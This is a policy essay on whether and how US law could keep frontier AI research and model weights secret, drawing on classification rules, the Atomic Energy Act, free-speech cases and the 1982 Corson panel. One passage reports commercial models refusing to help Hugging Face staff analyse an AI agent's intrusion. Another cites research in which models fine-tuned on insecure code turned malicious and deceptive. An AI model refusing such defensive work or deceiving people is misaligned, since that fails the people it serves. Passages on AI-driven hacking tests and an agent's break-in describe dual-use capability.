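Mathematicians had asked for more. After OpenAI approached several of them about an advisory board, they formed an independent, unpaid one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group collected more than 600 replies from the mathematical community and published its advice a week before the release. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.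 Constantin reports that it also asked for the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and warned of a "two-tier system" in which labs outrun everyone else.

Labs other than OpenAI also work this way. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had announced advances in mathematics, and that the systems involved included an unreleased research model.

Most AI research is harder for outsiders to check than a mathematical proof, which contains its own evidence. If a lab reports that a change in training made its newest model more honest, a reader who wants to test the claim needs that model or a very similar one, and usually some account of the training.

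The 722 manuscripts count as published under the export rules because OpenAI put them on a public website. BIS had also added mathematics to its definition of fundamental research in 2016, at an advisory committee's suggestion. The model that wrote the manuscripts is proprietary, so a foreign laboratory can learn every theorem in them but very little about how to build a system that proves them. It does learn that such a system is possible. The Corson panel considered the equivalent fact about the atomic bomb, that one could be built, to be the most important secret about it.

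### Why companies keep secrets without being told to

OpenAI kept its model private without a government order. A lab that publishes a training method gives it to competitors who did not pay for the experiments behind it, many of which failed. It also loses trade secret protection, which American law grants only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Investors add to the pressure for secrecy, because they have little reason to finance a training run if a rival can read how to repeat it.

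Companies also worry that rivals will copy a model using only its answers, which keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three had begun sharing information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect such attempts. A record of the model's reasoning is more useful to a copyist than the answer alone, so labs have grown careful about revealing it too. When OpenAI decided in 2024 not to show users its models' raw reasoning, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

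Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses the incentive as a formula. A private lab choosing how to release a model maximises

U = π − χJ

where π is the profit from that choice, J is the total harm that follows from it, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of the harm that the lab itself bears. A government that cared about the whole public would count all of J, along with benefits to people who never pay the lab. When χ is close to zero, the lab decides on profit alone.

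The formula helps to explain why commercial secrecy is a poor substitute for the bargain, even when it keeps much out of foreign hands. In the 1980s scientists wanted to publish and officials sometimes wanted to stop them. Today the labs already want to keep their most valuable methods private, so the government gets much of the secrecy it would otherwise have to impose. But companies protect what is valuable to them, which may not be what is dangerous. A lab may keep secret a harmless technique that halves its computing bill, and publish a commercially useless finding that helps attackers. Labs do sometimes withhold results on security grounds, as with certain encryption findings in 2026, but they decide for themselves when to do so.

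Labs have commercial reasons to publish as well. Publishing a solution to a problem advertises the model, attracts mathematicians as users and employees, and gives competitors little they can copy. This probably explains much of why labs publish their findings but keep their methods private.

### Who catches the errors

Recent episodes in mathematics support the Corson panel's claim that openness catches errors, at least for the findings that labs publish. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians pointed out that the answers were already in the literature, and he deleted the post after a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A claim about unnamed problems would have been much harder to refute.

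After the August release, outside mathematicians accused OpenAI of ignoring academic norms. The company answered that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI had already written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

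Defenders of commercial secrecy can reply that science has other ways of finding mistakes. A rival that builds something better exposes a weak method without having read it. Customers notice when a model fails. A lab can also hire testers and give them access to an unreleased model, which is more than most journal referees get. The labs' record supports this reply, because they have advanced quickly while disclosing less about their methods. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's view that secrecy slows whoever practises it. But the panel had whole countries in mind, and a leading lab can advance quickly while university researchers and smaller firms repeat work it finished a year earlier.

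Rivals and testers are also more likely to catch a fault that makes the product worse, because somebody loses money by it, than to correct a lab that overstates how safe its model is. A competitor who discovers a flaw in another lab's safety method may avoid the flaw and say nothing. Hired testers work under contracts, and the lab can decide what they see and whether they may publish. A tester who accepts such a limit has accepted a proprietary restriction, so the findings fail the BIS test just as the lab's own secret work does.

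Open weights would let outsiders check for themselves. Commey notes that people can audit and adapt a downloaded model locally, whereas a company that hosts its model can monitor users and withdraw access. He also argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. Spies and well-funded rivals may steal the weights or copy the model through its answers, while a small group of security researchers has to wait. His baseline case assumes, without measurements, that sophisticated adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. He stresses that these figures don't settle whether release is better. Anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, and the lab can't recall the copies. The Corson panel did not have to weigh this risk, because checking a published paper on transistors did not give a physicist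 a working transistor.

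## Classification and its reach over privately produced information

A lab that keeps a training method secret for commercial reasons may later publish it to attract researchers, or an engineer may leave and describe it at a conference. Classification is the one instrument NSDD-189 gives officials for preventing such disclosures in federally funded university research. But officials ordinarily cannot classify what a company discovers for itself with its own money.

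### What officials may classify

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying information. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats it as current law, and neither of the AI directives that Trump signed in June 2026 amends it. Under its three levels of secrecy, officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

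An official who wants to classify information for the first time must meet four conditions. First, the official must have the authority to classify, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and the subordinates to whom they delegate it in writing. Second, the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Third, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that releasing the information would do. Fourth, the government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced.

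A secret training method could easily meet the order's conditions on subject and damage, since it relates to national security and an official could describe what a rival army would gain from it. But it does not meet the ownership condition, because the company owns the method, developed it for its own products and keeps it on its own computers. The order includes that condition in its definition of "information", so it applies however dangerous the method is. Nothing in the public text of the White House's NSPM-11 changes this.

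The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This mostly helps scientists who work with federal money, since the ownership condition already protects a lab's private research. Basic research that does clearly relate to national security, as a new theorem about breaking codes could, remains eligible for classification.

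Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. They must also set a date for classification to end, normally within ten years and at most 25. But nobody can sue to enforce these rules, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. People with authorised access can challenge a decision inside the agency and appeal to an interagency panel. An outside scientist can ask the agency to review classified information for release and, if it refuses, appeal to the same panel.

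### Contracts, clearances and classified data

A company can bring some of its work under the order by doing business with the government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Whatever a company makes for the department under such an agreement meets the ownership condition. If a contractor's employee creates information that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it immediately and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

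It is less clear whether the government can classify a model that the company built before it signed. The Obama administration's order doesn't define "control". The Pentagon controls the copy of the weights on its own network, and might argue that this is enough to classify them. But the company also keeps the same weights in its own data centre and uses them to serve ordinary customers. It would be a large step to say that installing a copy gave the government control over the original.

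Security clearances give the government influence over people regardless of who employs them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* (2004), current and former employees and contractors who have had access to classified information must submit some of their writing for prepublication review. The Agriculture Department's instructions covered anything that might draw on classified knowledge, including lectures and works of fiction. In 1980, the Supreme Court enforced a CIA prepublication agreement against Frank Snepp, a former officer who had published a book without permission.

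A lab researcher who once worked at the NSA may have to show the agency a paper that the government did not fund. The duty doesn't cover discoveries that don't draw on classified knowledge, although the researcher and the agency may disagree about which discoveries qualify. If a lab obtained clearances for a whole research team, the agency would have a reason to read much of what the team wrote. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work.

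Anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its markings, even without authority to classify anything. If an agency tests a model with classified questions about weapons, a lab report that repeats those questions is classified too. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that the lab retrains to correct a weakness the test exposed. The classification order counts "generating in new form" as a way of reproducing classified information, and an official could argue that the new weights do this. A lab would want a written answer before accepting the test results.

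A lab can avoid all of this by refusing the contract, the clearances and the data, except under the Atomic Energy Act, which applies even if the lab refuses them.

### Restricted Data

During the Second World War, physicists began withholding their own results before the government told them to. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The act creates a separate category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified.

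Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act is secret from the moment it exists, even if private researchers produce it without government help, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It is commonly called "born secret" because no official has to read it, mark it or describe the damage it could do. Under the executive order on classification, by contrast, information stays open until an official acts. The Act takes precedence wherever the two overlap. Few other statutes reach private work in this way, though patent officials can impose secrecy orders on private inventions.

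The 1954 version of the Atomic Energy Act let industry see Restricted Data for civilian nuclear power, and directed officials to encourage the spread of technical information when this posed no undue risk. A company could work in the field if its staff obtained clearances and followed the security rules.

In the early 1970s, KMS Fusion, a privately funded company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to generate power by using lasers to compress pellets of hydrogen fuel until they fused. The Atomic Energy Commission thought the physics was too close to that of the hydrogen bomb and treated the company's ideas as Restricted Data. It eventually let KMS continue under a contract that provided no federal money but bound the company to the commission's security rules. Agencies normally obtain such agreements by paying for research, but the commission obtained this one through its statutory authority.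 In 1974 the company reported that it had produced fusion neutrons.

Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed the SILEX process for enriching uranium with lasers. The US and Australian governments signed an agreement on the technology in 1999, and in 2001 the Energy Department determined that parts of this privately developed process were Restricted Data. The commercial project continued despite the secrecy, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in North Carolina to use the process.

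With both SILEX and a closed-weight model, a company can sell the output while keeping the method secret. But a buyer learns little about the lasers from enriched uranium, whereas rivals can use a model's answers to copy it.

Both companies also worked in a field where the government already controlled the materials and licensed the plants, whereas an AI company can buy chips and electricity on the open market. Mark and Scher expect the physical barriers to fall further as more efficient methods let developers train capable models on ordinary hardware, which would make a secrecy rule much harder to enforce than it was for nuclear weapons.

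### The *Progressive* case

A court has directly considered the born-secret rule only once. In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), in *Born Secret*, recount what followed. They were scientists at Argonne National Laboratory who reviewed a draft for the magazine and later helped with its defence, so they weren't neutral, but they also criticised the article.

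Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials, and worked out from this how a hydrogen bomb might be arranged. The reviewers found serious technical errors in his draft, along with some plausible ideas that were new to them. The draft had no dimensions or other numbers, and they thought a country that started from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. But one of them worried that it would make the hydrogen bomb seem less mysterious and prompt somebody to start developing one.

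The Energy Department learned of the article because a graduate student who had received a draft passed it to a political scientist at MIT, who gave it to the department. The editors then sent officials the final version and asked them to check its accuracy. Information can be legally secret from birth without the government knowing that it exists. Officials would have the same difficulty learning of an unpublished training method.

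The government went to court on 8 March 1979, and the next day a judge temporarily barred publication. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, reasoning that freedom of speech could not extend to information destructive enough to endanger life, and with it the ability to speak. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared about six months late.

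The injunction shows that a judge may enforce the born-secret rule against a journalist who has no clearance and no government documents, but it settles little else. It was one trial judge's preliminary decision, no appeals court reviewed it, and it doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is valid. The outcome also showed that an injunction against one publisher achieves little when several people can work out the same information.

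### Free speech and an AI secrecy law

If Congress passed a similar law for AI research, a lab or scientist who wanted to publish could challenge it under the First Amendment. Courts are more hostile to prior restraint, a government ban imposed before publication, than to punishment afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers still use his phrase as the test.

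Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme for classifying private AI research would be a prior restraint of this classic kind, and that the government would struggle to meet the test. The judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but a court asked to suppress a paper on training methods would have to accept a longer chain of events, in which somebody reads the paper, builds a better model and then uses it, or loses control of it, with terrible results. Mark and Scher's doubts about the legality of research classification carry extra weight because they work at organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and consider it a sound policy.

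This is the strongest part of their analysis, because a scientific paper is speech on any view. They acknowledge that courts might protect commercial research less than academic research, but no court has decided that for AI. Better evidence could also change the result in a particular case. If tests showed that a model trained by a certain method could disable a power grid, the government could show a judge those results, but it would still have to prove that the danger depended on the paper.

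The law on code is less certain. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal trial court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999 and held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place.

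Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In his case, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. Mark and Scher list later decisions in which courts upheld restrictions on software that breaks copy protection, gives trading advice or helps people make untraceable guns. In most of them, the judges accepted that the government was regulating what the software did, whether or not the code was also speech.

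Mark and Scher infer from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable text, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody discusses individually and that serve as instructions to a machine. In this respect they resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein* didn't protect.

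The inference about algorithms follows closely from *Junger*. The inference about weights rests on an analogy, to which there is a good reply. A language model's main function is to produce language, and Mark and Scher themselves think the Constitution protects text that people write with a model's help. A government that banned a set of weights because of what the model might tell its users would be regulating them for their content, even if the weights aren't speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on source code, weights or the output of language models.

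Licensing, which would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, has better prospects in court than secrecy. Courts have accepted licences that affect speech when the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal. A law that doesn't single out particular topics need only serve an important government interest, while one that targets certain content faces the much harder test of being narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

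Safety tests for instructions on making pathogens probably do target content. Mark and Scher argue that such a law could survive, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. The case supports their argument on imminence, but it concerned direct help to named foreign groups. A developer that posts weights for everyone is further removed from any attacker, and most people who download them will have lawful purposes.

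The president would also need a new statute to classify private AI research in general. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance, and no existing statute lets an agency classify such research. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, a weak substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict information.

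These limits would matter less to a frontier lab than to a university or an open-weight developer. A lab that wants to keep its weights private has no speech for the government to suppress. A law requiring it to guard its data centre and vet its engineers would resemble ordinary security regulation more than the injunction against *The Progressive*. The constitutional problem would arise if the lab or a former employee wanted to publish.

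### Where a line could run

Any such law would also have to define what was secret. The Atomic Energy Act defines it by subject, and a physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns the design of a bomb. An AI law could similarly cover "all data concerning" the training of advanced models. Researchers would then know before starting that their work fell under the rule, which is the intent of NSDD-189. But the category would include much of what universities teach, because, as Mark and Scher observe, the algorithms behind frontier models are close or identical to those in graduate courses. A narrower subject, such as methods for breaking encryption, would be easier to defend and would leave most AI research unrestricted. But it would not cover a general improvement in training that incidentally made a model better at breaking encryption.

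The government could define what it restricts by the amount of computing used instead of by subject. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company can estimate that figure before training begins, so officials could decide early whether to restrict a model. But the computing needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing after about three years and four months. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in more harmless models. A compute threshold is also of little use for deciding which papers to restrict, because an important idea may come from a small experiment.

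Officials could instead test what a finished model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, does this through a voluntary scheme that uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. Capability is closest to what worries officials, but they can measure it only after the model is built, when the engineers already know how they built it. A model may also become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or train it further.

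Compulsory testing would also raise legal problems. A licensing law needs clear standards, and a developer can't check its work against a threshold it isn't allowed to see. Agencies would also have to revise the tests as models improved. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a significant federal rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and up to another 90 afterwards, unless Congress creates an exemption.

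Model weights are the clearest place to draw the line for classification. They are a definite set of files, a lab knows where it keeps them, and a guard can tell whether someone has copied them. If Mark and Scher are right, weights also have the weakest claim to protection as speech. A rule that covered only the weights would leave scientists free to publish, but it would not cover training methods.

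To classify the dangerous part of a model, an official would also have to classify everything else in it. A weapon design has one main use, and its author can put it in a document separate from the rest of physics. Under the Obama administration's order, officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, and should move the secret part into an addendum when it is small. They can't do this with model weights, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably identify the ones that would help someone make a pathogen. The same numbers help a student with biology homework and a company with its vaccine research.

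Developers can try leaving dangerous texts out of the training data. This should help with specialised facts that a model couldn't easily work out for itself. It is less reliable against a model that reasons well, because such a model can do what Morland did in the article that alarmed the Energy Department, which was to combine public facts into something that officials considered secret. The executive order lets officials classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something new and damaging. But this rule covers only compilations that already exist and that the government owns or controls, while a model can make a new one whenever a user asks.

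Further training is an imprecise remedy as well. Mark and Scher cite research in which some language models trained to write insecure code became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. That experiment concerned behaviour rather than knowledge, but it suggests that it is hard to change one part of a model without affecting others.

A company that hosts its own model can also refuse dangerous questions or answer them only for customers it has vetted. This lets it restrict some uses of the model while allowing others, and change the restrictions as it learns more. The approach works only while the company keeps the weights to itself.

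The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who or what produces the data. If a commercial model worked out an unpublished feature of a nuclear weapon, its answer would appear to be Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it. Someone might then argue that the model's weights had contained Restricted Data all along, which would make a product with millions of users a nuclear secret. A court would probably try to avoid that conclusion, but the definition covers "all data" about nuclear weapon design, so there is no obvious way to do so.

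## Applying the 1982 panel's four tests to frontier AI

The Corson panel also had to decide where restrictions on research should begin. In its 1982 report, the National Academy of Sciences panel recommended no limits on university research unless the work involved a technology that met four criteria at once:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
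- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls.

Most research would fail at least one of these tests. The National Academy of Sciences panel gave two examples. Work on monoclonal antibodies was moving quickly but offered no significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military importance, but the science was mature and changed slowly.

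Some research would meet all four criteria without warranting classification. For this gray area the panel allowed at most two limits, both set in a written agreement. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project, though not from campus buildings or courses. It could also require researchers to send certain manuscripts to a government agency when they submitted them to a journal. The agency then had 60 days to seek changes but could not order them. The panel wanted the government to keep a regular count of such restrictions.

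The panel wrote its four tests for universities with federal contracts, so applying them to a frontier lab is a thought experiment. It is still useful because the tests are the panel's most exact account of when openness does too much harm. Below, China takes the place of the Soviet Union, and the technology is either a secret training method or the weights of a closed model.

### Speed and military use

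Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into one index of capability. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Training methods can also become products quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 59 days later. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that both used the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers build up particular skills. Z.ai may have started that work before June, but a training method can reach customers within months. Weights need no further development, so methods and weights both meet the criterion on speed.

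Weights also have direct military applications, since the Pentagon already runs classified tasks on commercial models. A training method has none by itself, but it meets the panel's alternative condition, which covers dual-use technology involving production techniques. The panel thought scientific concepts had little practical use without the "recipe", the steps that turn them into a product. The general ideas behind language models are in textbooks, but labs keep back the recipe, including the choice of data and the order of the training stages. GLM-5.3 suggests how much a better recipe can add to an existing model.

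The panel worried especially about foreign visitors on research teams, because it thought people picked up know-how through long hands-on work. Engineers who develop a training method remember which experiments failed, but much of the method exists as code and data that a thief could copy. Someone who steals a model's weights needs even less know-how but does need hardware. Commey notes that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its largest model, Kimi K3.

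Both outputs meet the military-use test, but so would almost any advance in general-purpose AI. The panel could exempt monoclonal antibodies because it saw no military use for them. It is hard to think of an important training method that officials could exempt on the same grounds.

### What a rival military would gain

The best public evidence on military advantage concerns hacking. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 into attacks that let an intruder run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. In a simulated 32-step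 attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5.

A foreign agency that stole the best US weights would therefore gain an ability that Kimi K3 lacked. The testers disabled the US companies' outer safeguards, and a thief could also run the models without them. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The results also can't show what Chinese agencies have built in secret.

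The panel was reassuring partly because it found that Soviet weapons designers were slow to adopt new science. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to hack governments and companies and to strengthen its army. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from restrictions on them, but if it is right, China would use stolen model weights much sooner than the Soviet Union would have used new research.

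Some training methods would help Chinese labs more than others. Brookings, a think tank, describes these labs as short of computing power and capital. A technique that halves the computing needed for a model would help them a great deal, while one that works only on an enormous training run would help them much less in the near term. So model weights probably meet the criterion on military advantage, at least for hacking, but only some training methods do.

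### Whether the United States is the only source

According to Epoch AI's index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, so the panel's clause about friendly countries matters little for now. Chinese models in the index have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, so the United States is the only source of the most capable models for some months at a time.

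Estimates of the lag in months depend on who measures it and how. Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up and gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher.

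Governments also measure the gap. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields, and later published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The British institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure for the same skills.

| Models | Abilities | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
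|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
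| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Estimates of the gap differ even for a single model. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall, but yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another index and got 3.4 months. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one reason is that an analyst can match the trailing model to the frontier model just above or just below it, which lengthens or shortens the gap.

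Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, for two reasons. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. CAISI's results fit this. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on one CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected similar tuning in Kimi K3, though he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Second, US labs don't always release their best models, so a comparison of released models misses part of their lead.

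Some reports give the gap between the US and China as a percentage of benchmark scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a fall to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily, a state newspaper, put the gap at about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to the sole-source question because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a small difference in points can still represent many months of work.

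The gap has no steady trend either. It narrowed for hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, then may have widened again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Distillation complicates the panel's criterion because a foreign substitute may be derived from an American model. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If such accusations are true, China is less of an independent source than the table suggests. But keeping weights and training methods secret would not stop distillation.

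### Whether a lead of months is worth guarding

One view is that secrecy achieves little if a rival will have something similar within six months. The panel warned against assuming that controls on a technology will keep it from others for long. Restrictions on American labs also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained. Anyone can then download them, including the people the restrictions were meant to stop.

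The opposing view is that a few months can be enough to prepare. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders benefit from finding and repairing such flaws a few months earlier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that AI may soon speed up AI research. A small lead could then grow, and each American model that a Chinese lab distils would help that lab keep pace.

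This disagreement is largely about who uses the time. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. On the other side, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

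Commey turns this question into a model. Suppose a lab withholds its weights. Sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, and each group has a constant chance per year, λ, of finding one. Release helps a group only if it would otherwise still be searching, so the capability that release adds after t years is, on average,

ΔC = q e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline search times correspond to rates of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, adversaries would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. If the model were equally useful to both, release would add more to the defenders. With rates of 0.2 and 1.5 instead, it would add about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries.

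Small-time attackers have few other ways to get a frontier model, so releasing one gives them nearly its full benefit, which can outweigh every other consideration. If a hostile state already has a substitute, withholding the model doesn't change what that state can do, and the remaining reason to withhold it is to keep it from small-time attackers. The panel's sole-source criterion is based on similar reasoning but doesn't account for defenders who need the technology themselves.

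The model also covers a head start for selected defenders. If they put protections in place at a rate μ, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before public release at time τ is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's value of 2.5 a year for μ, a 60-day head start succeeds about 31% of the time and a six-month one about 60%. On these illustrative numbers, months matter a good deal.

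The model assumes that each group searches independently, that access is all or nothing, and that the lab keeps to its announced plan. Independence is the hardest assumption to accept. When Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Permanent controlled access came out best in 18% of them, but that share varied from 8% to 32% when he narrowed or widened the input ranges. The exercise is more useful for identifying what officials would need to measure than for deciding what they should do. It also covers only finished models, not training methods.

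### A 60-day review at a lab's pace

The weights of the newest American model probably pass all four tests, but only until a comparable foreign model appears. Any restriction based on the tests would need an expiry date, and officials would have to keep measuring the gap between American and foreign models. A training method passes the tests on speed and military use, but the other two are open to dispute. Researchers can make the same discovery independently, as happened with encryption findings in 2026, and officials can't easily tell whether a Chinese lab has already found the method, because foreign labs can keep secrets too.

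The limit on foreign nationals would suit a lab fairly well, because people on a training team gain know-how through the kind of long, hands-on work that worried the panel. But the lab would lose skilled researchers, some of whom might go to work for a rival.

Manuscript review would be workable for most papers on AI methods. Google DeepMind already holds some of its papers for six months, so a 60-day review could fit within that delay. Volume could be a problem, because an agency with 60 days to review the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted on one day in October would have to review about twelve a day. The review would also miss the most valuable methods, because labs don't write them up for publication.

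Applying the same 60 days to models would be harder. Epoch AI's release dates show that OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at intervals of 56, 28 and 49 days. If a 60-day review had begun on each release date, the next model would have come out before the review ended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out 73 and 70 days apart, only 10 to 13 days longer than such a review. Reviews could overlap, so a lab could still release as many models a year. But if each model reached customers two months later, the delay would use up half of a four-month public lead. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release.

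The panel could leave out any power to order changes because it expected the researcher and the government's contract manager to settle nearly every disagreement by talking, and both knew that the government could classify the work if they failed. A lab that trains a model with its own money has no contract manager, and officials ordinarily can't classify what it makes, so the lab could hear their objections for 60 days and then release the model unchanged.

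## Export controls and pre-release review as substitutes

In 2026 federal officials used two substitutes for the research contract and the classification order. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national, no matter who funded the work. Security agencies can also test a new model before its release, if the developer agrees.

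### How reading code becomes an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, "technology" means information in any form needed to develop, produce or use a product, program or other technology, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. A lab's training recipe fits that description because an engineer needs it to develop the model. The rules treat software separately and distinguish the source code people write from the object code machines run.

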